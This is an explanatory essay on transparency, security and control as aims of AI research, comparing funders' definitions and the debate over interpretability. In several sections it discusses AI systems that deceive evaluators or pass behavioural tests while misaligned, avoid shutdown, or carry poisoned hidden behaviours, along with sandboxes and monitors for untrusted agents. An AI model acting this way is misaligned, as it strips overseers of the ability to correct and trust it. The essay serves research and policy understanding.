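# Transparency, security and control as research aims for advanced AI: what the terms mean and which should come first

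## The three aims and how research priorities are compared

Transparency, security and control are three aims of research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and private funders pay for work on all three, but money is short. A funder with one grant left might have to choose between a university group that studies how AI models work inside, engineers who protect the models from attackers, and a team that builds ways to keep AI systems under human direction.

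Transparency is the degree to which people can learn how an AI system works, why it acted as it did, or how its developers built and tested it. A system is at least partly transparent if an engineer can trace a wrong medical answer to the part of the model that produced it. Security is protection against deliberate attack, theft or misuse, such as keeping a foreign intelligence service from copying a company's model off its servers. Control is the ability to direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system. In the simplest case, an operator presses stop halfway through a job and the system stops.

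### Models and agents

All three aims usually concern a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They start with a large network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers run huge quantities of text, images or computer code through the network, and when the output is inaccurate, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, without anyone writing those detectors by hand.

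Training produces, in effect, a very long list of numbers, called weights. A person can read every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer, which is why transparency is a research problem. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, so theft matters a great deal.

An AI agent is a system, usually with such a model at its core, that acts in the world with limited human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent takes a goal, makes a plan, uses software tools, records what happened and repeats the process. *AI Forge* (2026), a guide from the US defence research agency DARPA for university teams seeking its funding, describes the effect on transparency: people used to ask why a model produced a certain word, and now they also have to ask why a system took a certain series of actions.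 Agents also make control harder, because a failure may do damage before a person checks.

### Misuse and misalignment

Harm from AI can start with a person or with the system, and the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches or outdoes skilled people at most mental work, sorts the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is a user who acts against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly does something harmful that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system whose confident answers survive human checking although the system has the information that they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely and includes biases that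 training has ingrained, so the category is much wider than deliberate deceit.

They leave out plain mistakes, such as an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They argue that ordinary safety engineering works fairly well when there is no adversary. That seems right, and it explains why so much of the debate is about adversaries. A system that passes 999 tests in 1,000 may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker will look for the one it fails. The categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights, and the developer would then face both misuse and misalignment.

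Alignment is the work of making a system's own goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Even if it succeeded, the other aims would still be needed, because developers and users can intend different things, as when the user is a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that alignment need not do so in principle. Alignment may also fail, so Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence for a model that turns out to be misaligned. They would limit what it can access and monitor what it does.

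### An early list of aims

Researchers were dividing this work into named aims by 2015. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research on the grounds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It drew more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The longer paper behind the letter has the same title and first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) split the computer science research into four areas, one for each way a system can fail its makers.

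Verification is meant to answer the question "Did I build the system right?" The ideal is a proof that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour meets certain requirements. Programmers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a formal specification.

A proof of that kind is only as good as the requirements in it, so validity is a separate question: "Did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. This meets the requirement perfectly, but the requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can rule out this sort of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

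Russell and colleagues defined security as the problem of preventing intentional manipulation by people without authority over the system. They listed control last and summarized it with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Their near-term example was a self-driving car handing the wheel back to a human. Their long-term concern was that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task would tend to avoid being shut down, since it can't complete the task once it is off. They wanted research on designs without that tendency, which they called corrigible.

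Transparency was not one of the four. The word appears once in the paper, in a passing question about how to encourage openness and public debate over autonomous weapons. The likeliest reason is that the three had in mind agents made of separate modules with known jobs (one predicts, one holds the goals, one picks the action), which they hoped to verify. An engineer who designed a part to do a particular job does not need to discover what it does. They did warn that learning makes verification much harder. The large networks that came to dominate the field have no such labelled parts, and work on explaining them now serves some of the purposes that proof was meant to serve.

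Current lists partly differ from this. DARPA's programme lists interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour, above all from its internal workings), control, and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep performing as intended while someone tries to make it fail). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has headings for validation and verification. Some work is also now labelled differently. Russell and colleagues put "containers" for badly behaved AI systems under security, as a defence against attack from within, while DARPA puts sandboxes, which are nearly the same thing, under control. This difference alone would make a comparison of spending on "security" and "control" across the decade inaccurate.

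### Comparing aims by the extra dollar

A list of aims does not rank them. The usual tool for ranking is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013 for a grant-making project, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form it is a product:

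good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms in brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The factors are defined this precisely so that the intermediate units cancel. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two research aims that could receive the same million dollars.

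| | Aim A | Aim B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (units of good per 1% of the problem solved) | 10 | 6 |
| Tractability (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra $1 million) | 1 | 2 |
| Units of good per extra $1 million | 2 | 6 |

Aim A already has $100 million, so another $1 million is a 1% increase. It solves 0.2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. Aim B has $50 million, so the same grant is a 2% increase. It solves 1% of the problem and does 6 units of good. The grant therefore does three times as much good if it goes to Aim B, even though Aim B is the less important problem.

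People who argue about priorities often confuse the value of solving a problem completely with marginal value, the good that the next dollar does on top of what others already spend. A matters more by the first measure, because a complete solution to it would be worth 1,000 units and a complete solution to B only 600. B is ahead on marginal value, which is the measure a funder needs, but its lead shrinks as its budget grows. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, starts from the expectation of diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities first. Suppose each doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem. B's marginal value then falls to 2 units per million dollars, level with A's, when its budget reaches $150 million. A donor with $1 million should therefore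 give it all to B, while a government with $300 million should give B the first $100 million and split the rest between the two. For the same reason, 80,000 Hours advises large groups to consider how best to spread people across problems rather than look for a single best problem.

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, "tractability" means progress per percentage increase in resources. In ordinary use it means progress per extra dollar or year of work, which already takes the size of the existing budget into account. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary meaning in *Expert Survey*, asking whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in an area. They then multiplied importance by tractability and were right to leave out a separate score for neglectedness, which would have counted the size of the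 existing budget twice.

How much weight neglectedness deserves is disputed. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement value it highly with very little justification. The criticism has some merit, because neglect makes extra funding more useful only if returns diminish from the start, and they may not. A research group that needs access to a large model before it can run one experiment gets almost nothing from the first small grant. 80,000 Hours concedes that increasing returns might hold at very small scales, and adds that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. DARPA claims that companies neglect its national-security problems for such a reason, because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. This is less obviously true of security in the ordinary sense, since a company has its own motive to protect its most valuable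 product from theft. That work counts when judging how neglected security is, even if no safety funder pays for it.

How broadly a problem is defined also affects its score. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" scores better than "global health" because somebody has already picked out a promising part. "Protecting model weights from dishonest staff" has the same advantage over "transparency", so anyone who favors a particular aim can usually find a definition that helps it score well.

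The scores are also uncertain. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points or less (up to a factor of about 30) as more of a close call. Aim B's threefold lead in the table is roughly one point, so 80,000 Hours would hesitate to pick a winner even if the numbers were real estimates rather than invented ones. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which number a disagreement depends on.

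None of the three factors accounts for timing. Importance is how much harm people would avoid by solving a problem, while urgency is how much they lose by starting later. Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that the timing of work can change its value a great deal. For example, two equally important problems might both begin to do harm in five years, but one needs five years of sequential research and the other needs one. If work on both starts two years late, the slow problem does harm for two years before it is solved, while the quick one can still be solved in time. Delay is worst when nobody can undo the damage. Once a malicious actor has a copy of a model's weights, nobody can retrieve it, even if security improves a month later.

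## How governments and funders use the three terms

The clearest current case of a government funding all three aims together is in the United States. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". In it, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on the three subjects with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

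The White House mainly wanted AI that the government could use. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, the heading responds to the difficulty of using unpredictable AI systems in high-stakes national security work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, briefly defines interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain in human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such as China". These definitions are rough. The one for control is circular, and the one for robustness mentions only adversaries such as China, although a robust system must also withstand attacks from others.

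Much of what people ordinarily call security and transparency falls outside this heading. The plan has separate headings for protecting AI companies' innovations and for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, published its researchers' reactions to the plan. Bill Anderson-Samways saw an urgent need for DARPA to fund research on hardware and supply-chain security, because without it the new data centres might not withstand attacks by the most capable states. Oscar Delaney thought the plan "relatively light on transparency from domestic AI developers" and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. By transparency he meant companies telling outsiders about their internal models, not scientists working out how a model functions.

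### What AI Forge means by each word

DARPA, NSF and CAISI turned the recommendation into AI Forge, a programme of short university-led projects. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The participants agreed on a list of the problems that matter most for national security. DARPA used that list, the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan to write 15 research challenges, five for each aim. Universities will do the research, but neither DARPA nor NSF mentions them among the workshop participants, and DARPA asked them what they could offer only after it had the list.

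DARPA defines interpretability as making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". It wants explanations that a particular person can act on, such as an operator deciding whether to trust an output. One challenge is to show which internal mechanism produced a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress, whereas many current methods show only that some feature mattered to the decision. Another is to explain failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without any access to the model's internals. DARPA's version of interpretability is therefore wider than the study of what happens inside a model. It probably suits a government that buys AI from companies, since a company may not hand over the weights.

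DARPA defines control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which covers much more than the ability to shut a system down. The first control challenge deals with systems that have the wrong goals, either because the training objective did not capture what people wanted or because the system learned something that worked in training but fails in a new situation. Many researchers would call this alignment. DARPA also wants models that detect their own uncertainty and stop to ask a person.

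In another control challenge, researchers would assume that the agent can't be trusted and build a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can do and where information can flow. Checking every action before it happens would make the system too slow, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions wait for approval, while monitors check the rest afterwards or by sampling. A separate challenge is how to respond when an agent inside those limits starts to go wrong. The system might take away one of the agent's tools or change the signals inside the model while it is running.

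A fourth control challenge is provenance, a record of where every part of a system came from, which parts other AI systems wrote and what has changed since the last version. DARPA calls the benefit of such a record "transparency". A university could therefore win a control grant for work that another funder would list under transparency. That work could use cryptographic signatures, which a third funder would list under security.

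*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter inviting universities to take part, shortens the objective of control to "ensuring reliable performance", a description under which better accuracy might count as control.

Adversarial robustness is the narrowest of the three terms in DARPA's usage, because it covers only deliberate attack. One challenge is poisoned training data. Nobody can check all the text on the internet, and DARPA warns that even a very small, fixed number of planted files can give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Researchers would therefore try to limit the damage rather than find every bad file. Another challenge is that an attacker who takes over one agent in a group might use it to deceive the others. When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of IAPS had asked for work on interactions between agents.

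None of the 15 challenges is about stopping someone from stealing a model's weights. A company will not learn how to secure its servers from robustness research funded through AI Forge, even though both kinds of work are called AI security.

The robustness challenges also show that the programme aims to secure AI for operational use. A system that keeps learning from live data gives an attacker a permanent way in. DARPA acknowledges this but holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to secure such systems. A funder mainly worried about catastrophe might first have asked whether anybody should deploy them.

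### Who pays, and how much goes to each aim

In NSF's announcement, Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, gives another reason for spending public money besides the lack of a commercial payoff. Companies have huge models and computing power, universities do deep research, and some problems need both. This argument seems stronger because it can hold even if companies care about the problems, as the eight at the workshop presumably did. The programme gives teams cloud computing, and the cost does not count toward a project's main budget.

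NSF also hopes the research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, and it is reasonable to judge AI Forge partly by whether it does. But faster adoption is not evidence that the research has made AI safer, because a method that makes officials confident enough to deploy a system could raise the total risk if their confidence is misplaced.

In its request for information to universities, DARPA foresaw projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, a later page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, gives a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overheads. Awards last 12 months. Riverside Research handles the applications, and a governing council chooses which teams may pitch and which get money.

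Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with good interpretability and security groups has to choose between them. The division of money among the three aims will therefore depend on which proposals universities submit and which of those the council chooses. In late August 2026, the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

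Public figures do not yet show which aim AI Forge favours. DARPA's programme page gives no total budget, list of awards or breakdown of funding by aim. The first edition has an equal number of challenges for each aim, but spending could still be uneven, because the council could choose five control projects and no interpretability projects.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months and has since released a second edition. According to GovSignals, the new edition has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. Assurance concerns whether people can verify difficult AI results and justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

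| Area | Challenges in first edition | Challenges in second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | none | 2 |

Much of the drop from five interpretability challenges to two seems to be relabelling. In the first edition, checking scientific work by AI systems that exceed human expertise was an interpretability challenge, and gathering evidence that a system is fit for a mission was a control challenge. Both subjects are now under assurance. The new challenges are also broader, so their number is a poor measure of priority. In the first edition, control of AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own was an example in the discussion of sandboxes. It is now a full challenge, which does look like a substantive change.

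The government has renamed CAISI too. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a shift away from the word "safety" but found the main role largely unchanged. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of a September 2026 executive order that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies.

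NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists duties for the centre that are largely about security, in two senses. Staff will help developers make AI systems more secure against attack. They will also test whether the systems' abilities endanger the country, for example by helping someone build a chemical weapon. A model might do well on the first and badly on the second if its weights are impossible to steal but any paying customer can get dangerous help from it.

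### Britain separates control from alignment

In February 2025, four months before the Americans also dropped the word "safety", the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" in the new name therefore refers mostly to protecting the public from AI and from people who misuse it, which includes protecting AI systems from attackers.

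The institute uses more specific words in its grants. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million pot and has four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting harmful help, so this priority is the closest to adversarial robustness. Societal resilience means society's ability to withstand harm from AI that the other measures fail to prevent. The institute has not published how the £5 million is split among the four.

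The most important difference from DARPA is that British usage separates control from alignment. Control research aims to prevent harm from a system that may have the wrong goals, while alignment research aims to give it the right ones. DARPA calls both "control". If a university moved an alignment project from a British grant to an American one, official spending on "control" would rise without any change in the research. Interpretability is not one of the four British priorities, though a researcher might use it in work on control or alignment.

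The institute's larger fund is the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million and chose 60 projects in its first round. The government describes the fund's purpose as AI that is "safe, secure and under control". Security and control here describe what successful alignment would achieve, and neither has its own budget.

Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has used different terms again. It announced £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will act, state the safety requirements precisely, and have a "gatekeeper" check a proof that the system's actions will meet them. This is close to what Russell and colleagues called verification in 2015. The programme's name doesn't make clear which of the three terms applies. It could count as control, because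 the gatekeeper limits what a system does, or as transparency, because people could inspect the proof.

### Stages of development and legal duties

The Singapore Consensus reports list research priorities that international groups of scientists agreed on, and come with no grant money. The 2025 edition divides research into three stages: assessment, which measures a system's risks; development, which makes the system trustworthy, secure and reliable; and control, which means monitoring it after deployment and intervening when necessary. The edition takes "control" from engineering, where it means keeping a system's behaviour on target despite disturbances, usually by measuring the behaviour and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

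In the Singapore scheme, security is a quality that developers should build in. Neither security nor transparency has its own pillar. Control does, but it covers less than in DARPA's AI Forge. Training a model to have the right goals counts as development because it happens before deployment, while DARPA would call it control.

The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth pillar. The 2025 edition had included it under control, on the reasoning that society's response to AI is also a form of monitoring and correction. The change brings "control" closer to its everyday meaning, but it also means the term covers different work in the two editions.

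The European Union uses the terms for developers' duties rather than for research. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI law, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the Code, transparency means documentation. A developer records details such as how it trained the model and how much energy this took, then provides the relevant parts to regulators on request and to companies that build products on the model. A developer could complete this documentation without knowing why its model gives a particular answer.

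The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It counts protecting the weights from theft as part of security, which AI Forge does not. It covers control through "loss of control", one of four risks that developers of these models must always assess. The code contains no research budget, but it may still affect research. A company that has promised to protect its weights has a reason to pay for better ways of doing so, but a promise to keep documents up to date creates little demand for interpretability.

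### Private funders

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year, issued one of the most detailed calls for proposals, offering about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Its "model transparency" group included interpretability and methods for getting a model to write out its reasoning faithfully. It put tests of control measures in a different group, adversarial machine learning, with work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This grouping makes sense because a test of control, like a security test, usually has one team play a model that is trying to cause harm while another team tries to stop it. DARPA would file the same experiment under control, so the two funders classify work differently even where their interests overlap. The call did not fix how the money would be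 divided among the groups.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, began with a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. Its later call on trustworthy AI is organized around three problems: understanding misalignment, finding measurements and remedies that work across many systems, and overseeing systems more capable than people. Interpretability and control could each contribute to all three. Organizing the call by problem rather than by method lets a researcher who finds a better tool halfway through a grant switch to it without leaving the subject.

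The Foresight Institute, a small American non-profit, comes closest to using "security" as computer scientists do. It has funded work on cryptography, computer security and cooperation among AI agents. A project that lets two parties use a model without revealing their data to each other might fit within that work, although it would not help keep the model under human direction.

The following table sets the main programmes side by side.

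| Programme | Words used | What they mean there | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (US) | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness; assurance added later | Explaining behaviour; carrying out human intent; working under attack; justifying trust | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle; no total or split by aim published |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Blocking misuse; containing systems that may be misaligned; giving systems the right goals; helping society withstand harm | £5 million, up to £200,000 per project; no split by aim published |
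| Alignment Project (UK) | Alignment | AI that is "safe, secure and under control" | Over £27 million for a single aim |
| Safeguarded AI (UK, ARIA) | Safeguards, guarantees | Proof that a system's actions meet safety requirements | £59 million announced; the three aims are not budget lines |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Measuring risk; building trustworthy systems; monitoring and intervening after deployment; helping society cope | None |
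| General-purpose AI code (EU) | Transparency, safety and security | Documentation; managing severe risks, including theft of weights | None for research |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Model transparency, adversarial machine learning and others | Understanding models; attacking and testing them, including tests of control | About $40 million; no fixed split by aim |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety science, trustworthy AI | Understanding, measuring and overseeing misaligned systems | $10 million for the first programme; no split by the three aims |
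| Foresight Institute | Security, cryptography, cooperation | Protecting computers and data; making agents work together safely | Small grants; no split by the three aims |

The amounts in the money column can't be added up to give a total for each aim, because most of them cover several aims and different funders could classify the same project under different aims. To estimate reliably how neglected each aim is, one would have to sort individual grants by a single set of definitions.

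## What transparency means and why some put it first

People who want AI to be transparent may want any of four things. Suppose a bank's AI model turns down a mortgage application. An engineer might want to see the model's internal workings, meaning the calculations that led to the refusal. A loan officer might read what researchers call its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A regulator might ask for documentation of the system, such as what data the developer trained it on and how it did in tests. The public might want the developer to disclose how it handles safety in general, including which tests it runs and whether it has a more capable model that it hasn't released.

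NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, draws a different distinction, between three words that people often treat as synonyms. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached its decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means for the user. The bank's model would be transparent in this sense if applicants could find out that a model had made the decision and what information it had used. It would be explainable if an engineer could show how the model got from that information to a refusal, and interpretable if an applicant could understand that her debts were too large for her income. AI researchers mostly use "interpretability" for what NIST calls explainability, and some of them want to put this kind of transparency first.

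Making one of the four objects transparent does not make the others transparent. A developer can produce the kind of documentation described in the EU's code without understanding its model, and a company that could follow every calculation in its model could still keep the findings to itself. Even a complete account of those calculations would not show whether the developer had left bad test results out of its published report. Written reasoning is a partial exception because it can contain clues to the model's internal workings, but a model also performs calculations that never appear in the text.

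Governments can also do more about some of the four than about others. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that it is too early to make companies run interpretability tests, since nobody knows what such a law should require. He wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety and security practices instead, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. That seems right, because a government can order a company to publish what it already knows but not to make a scientific discovery.

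### Two methods for looking inside

Most of the debate is about mechanistic interpretability, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines as reverse-engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity. Researchers once hoped that each unit in the network would stand for one concept, and in image models this was sometimes true. Amodei describes a unit that detected cars based on whether the units for wheels were active just below. In language models, most units responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The likely reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

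A sparse autoencoder is a tool for untangling these combinations. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Call the activity in one layer x. The encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, with one number for each possible feature:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

W₁ is a table of learned weights and b₁ a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that most features can be off at any moment. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features:

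x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activity that one feature stands for. Training adjusts both tables and both lists of offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the numbers in f)

The first term measures how badly the decoder reconstructed x. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

A tiny example shows why the charge helps. Let x be (3, 4), and let there be three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, at a charge of 7λ. It can also do so with 5 of the third feature alone, and then the charge is only 5λ. Training therefore favours the description with one feature. (Researchers keep the patterns at a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the charge by making the features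 tiny and the patterns huge.)

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic used an AI system for this. Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be 3% of them at best. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

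A feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it, so researchers use activation patching to test for causes. Suppose they want to know which component of a model carries the information that a question is about Dallas. They write a clean prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a corrupted prompt that is identical except that it names Chicago. They score how strongly the model prefers "Austin" to "Springfield" as its answer.

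1. The researchers run the clean prompt and save the activity of every component. The score is 4.
2. They run the corrupted prompt. The score is −1, so the model now prefers Springfield.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activity of one component with what they saved from the clean run. The score is 2.5.

The two original scores are 5 points apart and the patch recovered 3.5, so this component restores 3.5/5 = 70% of the effect. If it had restored nothing, the researchers would have learned that it probably doesn't matter much here, even if it was very active. But the 70% result covers only two prompts, and it doesn't show what calculation the component performs or whether it does the same job when the question is about rivers.

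### Explanations that are fluent and wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually happened in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits the model. Faithfulness doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation is. The bank's model might write that the applicant's income was too low, which would sound sensible, when it actually refused her because of her postcode. The bank could check by raising the income on the form and leaving the postcode alone. If the model still refuses her however high the income, the explanation is false.

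Some well-known methods have failed tests of this kind. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. The maps often look right to people, but they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so they can't have been showing what the model had learned. In another case, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a single unit in a language model called BERT and found a clear pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different set of sentences.

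Both mistakes are easy to make because people tend to stop looking once they see a plausible pattern. Automation could make this worse. In its guide to AI Forge, DARPA warns that systems which generate explanations automatically may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", and that operators may then trust a model too much. A false explanation can be more dangerous than none, because operators without an explanation know they lack one.

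### The case for putting transparency first

Developers train a model's mechanisms rather than design them, which Amodei compares to growing a plant. He argues that training might therefore produce an unintended, undetected tendency to deceive people or seek power.

Tests of behaviour are a poor way to find such a tendency, because a model that is good at deception can behave as well in them as a safe one. Amodei compares testing for deceit with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. On this view, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart without seeing inside them. He thinks the same problem has kept the debate about AI risk stuck. Some people find the theoretical arguments for deception compelling and others find them laughable, and neither side can settle the matter because researchers can't "catch the models red-handed".

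He wants something like a brain scan, a check with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose, treat and then scan again. But he says they should be very reluctant to train a model directly on the results. The scan is valuable because it is independent of the training, and it would lose that independence if the model learned to produce good scans.

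The argument also applies to misuse. Developers discover a jailbreak only when somebody tries it and it works. Amodei suggests that if they could look inside a model, they might systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and he offers no experiment to support it.

In *AI Interpretability*, Schmidt Sciences gives much the same reason for funding the field. It wants tools that inspect "what models are thinking, and not merely what they are saying", and it chose deception as the main target because deceptive behaviour is appearing more often in the most advanced systems.

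Amodei puts transparency first because he thinks AI may become very powerful before people understand how it works. He wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He would bet strongly that a reliable scan will exist within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The scan could easily arrive too late on these dates, so he concludes that everyone should invest more now. Anthropic's less ambitious goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

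Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability, and he says openly that Anthropic will try to use it to gain an advantage over competitors, for example in industries that need to explain their decisions. That is no reason to dismiss his argument, and the part about the weakness of behavioural tests seems very strong. But that weakness doesn't show that interpretability will do better, and his critics mostly attack this inference.

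### Three doubts

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic interpretability researchers study models at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person's choices neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. When researchers compress that much, they lose the rare and odd cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

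They also point to past results, such as a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers found a group of units that seemed responsible for one task, but those units explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from more than a decade of work are "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale the work down.

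The argument about compression works against attempts to explain a whole model, but auditors rarely need to do that. A doctor can find a tumour without describing every cell, and an auditor might be able to describe one hidden goal in a sentence even if the whole model can't be described that briefly. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly accept this, saying that an "MRI for AI" would be useful and pointing out that a real MRI shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't trace thoughts through single neurons. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for broad patterns across many units and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he has a stake too. Representation engineering also works on the inside of the model, so a funder who agreed with the essay could move much of the money to a different kind of transparency research and still put transparency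 first.

Neel Nanda's doubt is harder to answer, because he leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to hold the view he criticizes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a post he wrote in a personal capacity, he argues that people notice the flaws of behavioural tests but forget to ask whether interpretability has equally deep ones. Its tools make errors, and superposition makes it hard to be sure what they have found. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. If researchers understand 99% of a model and find no deception, there might still be some in the remaining 1%. Without a breakthrough, Nanda does not expect either kind of method to make very advanced AI highly reliable, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

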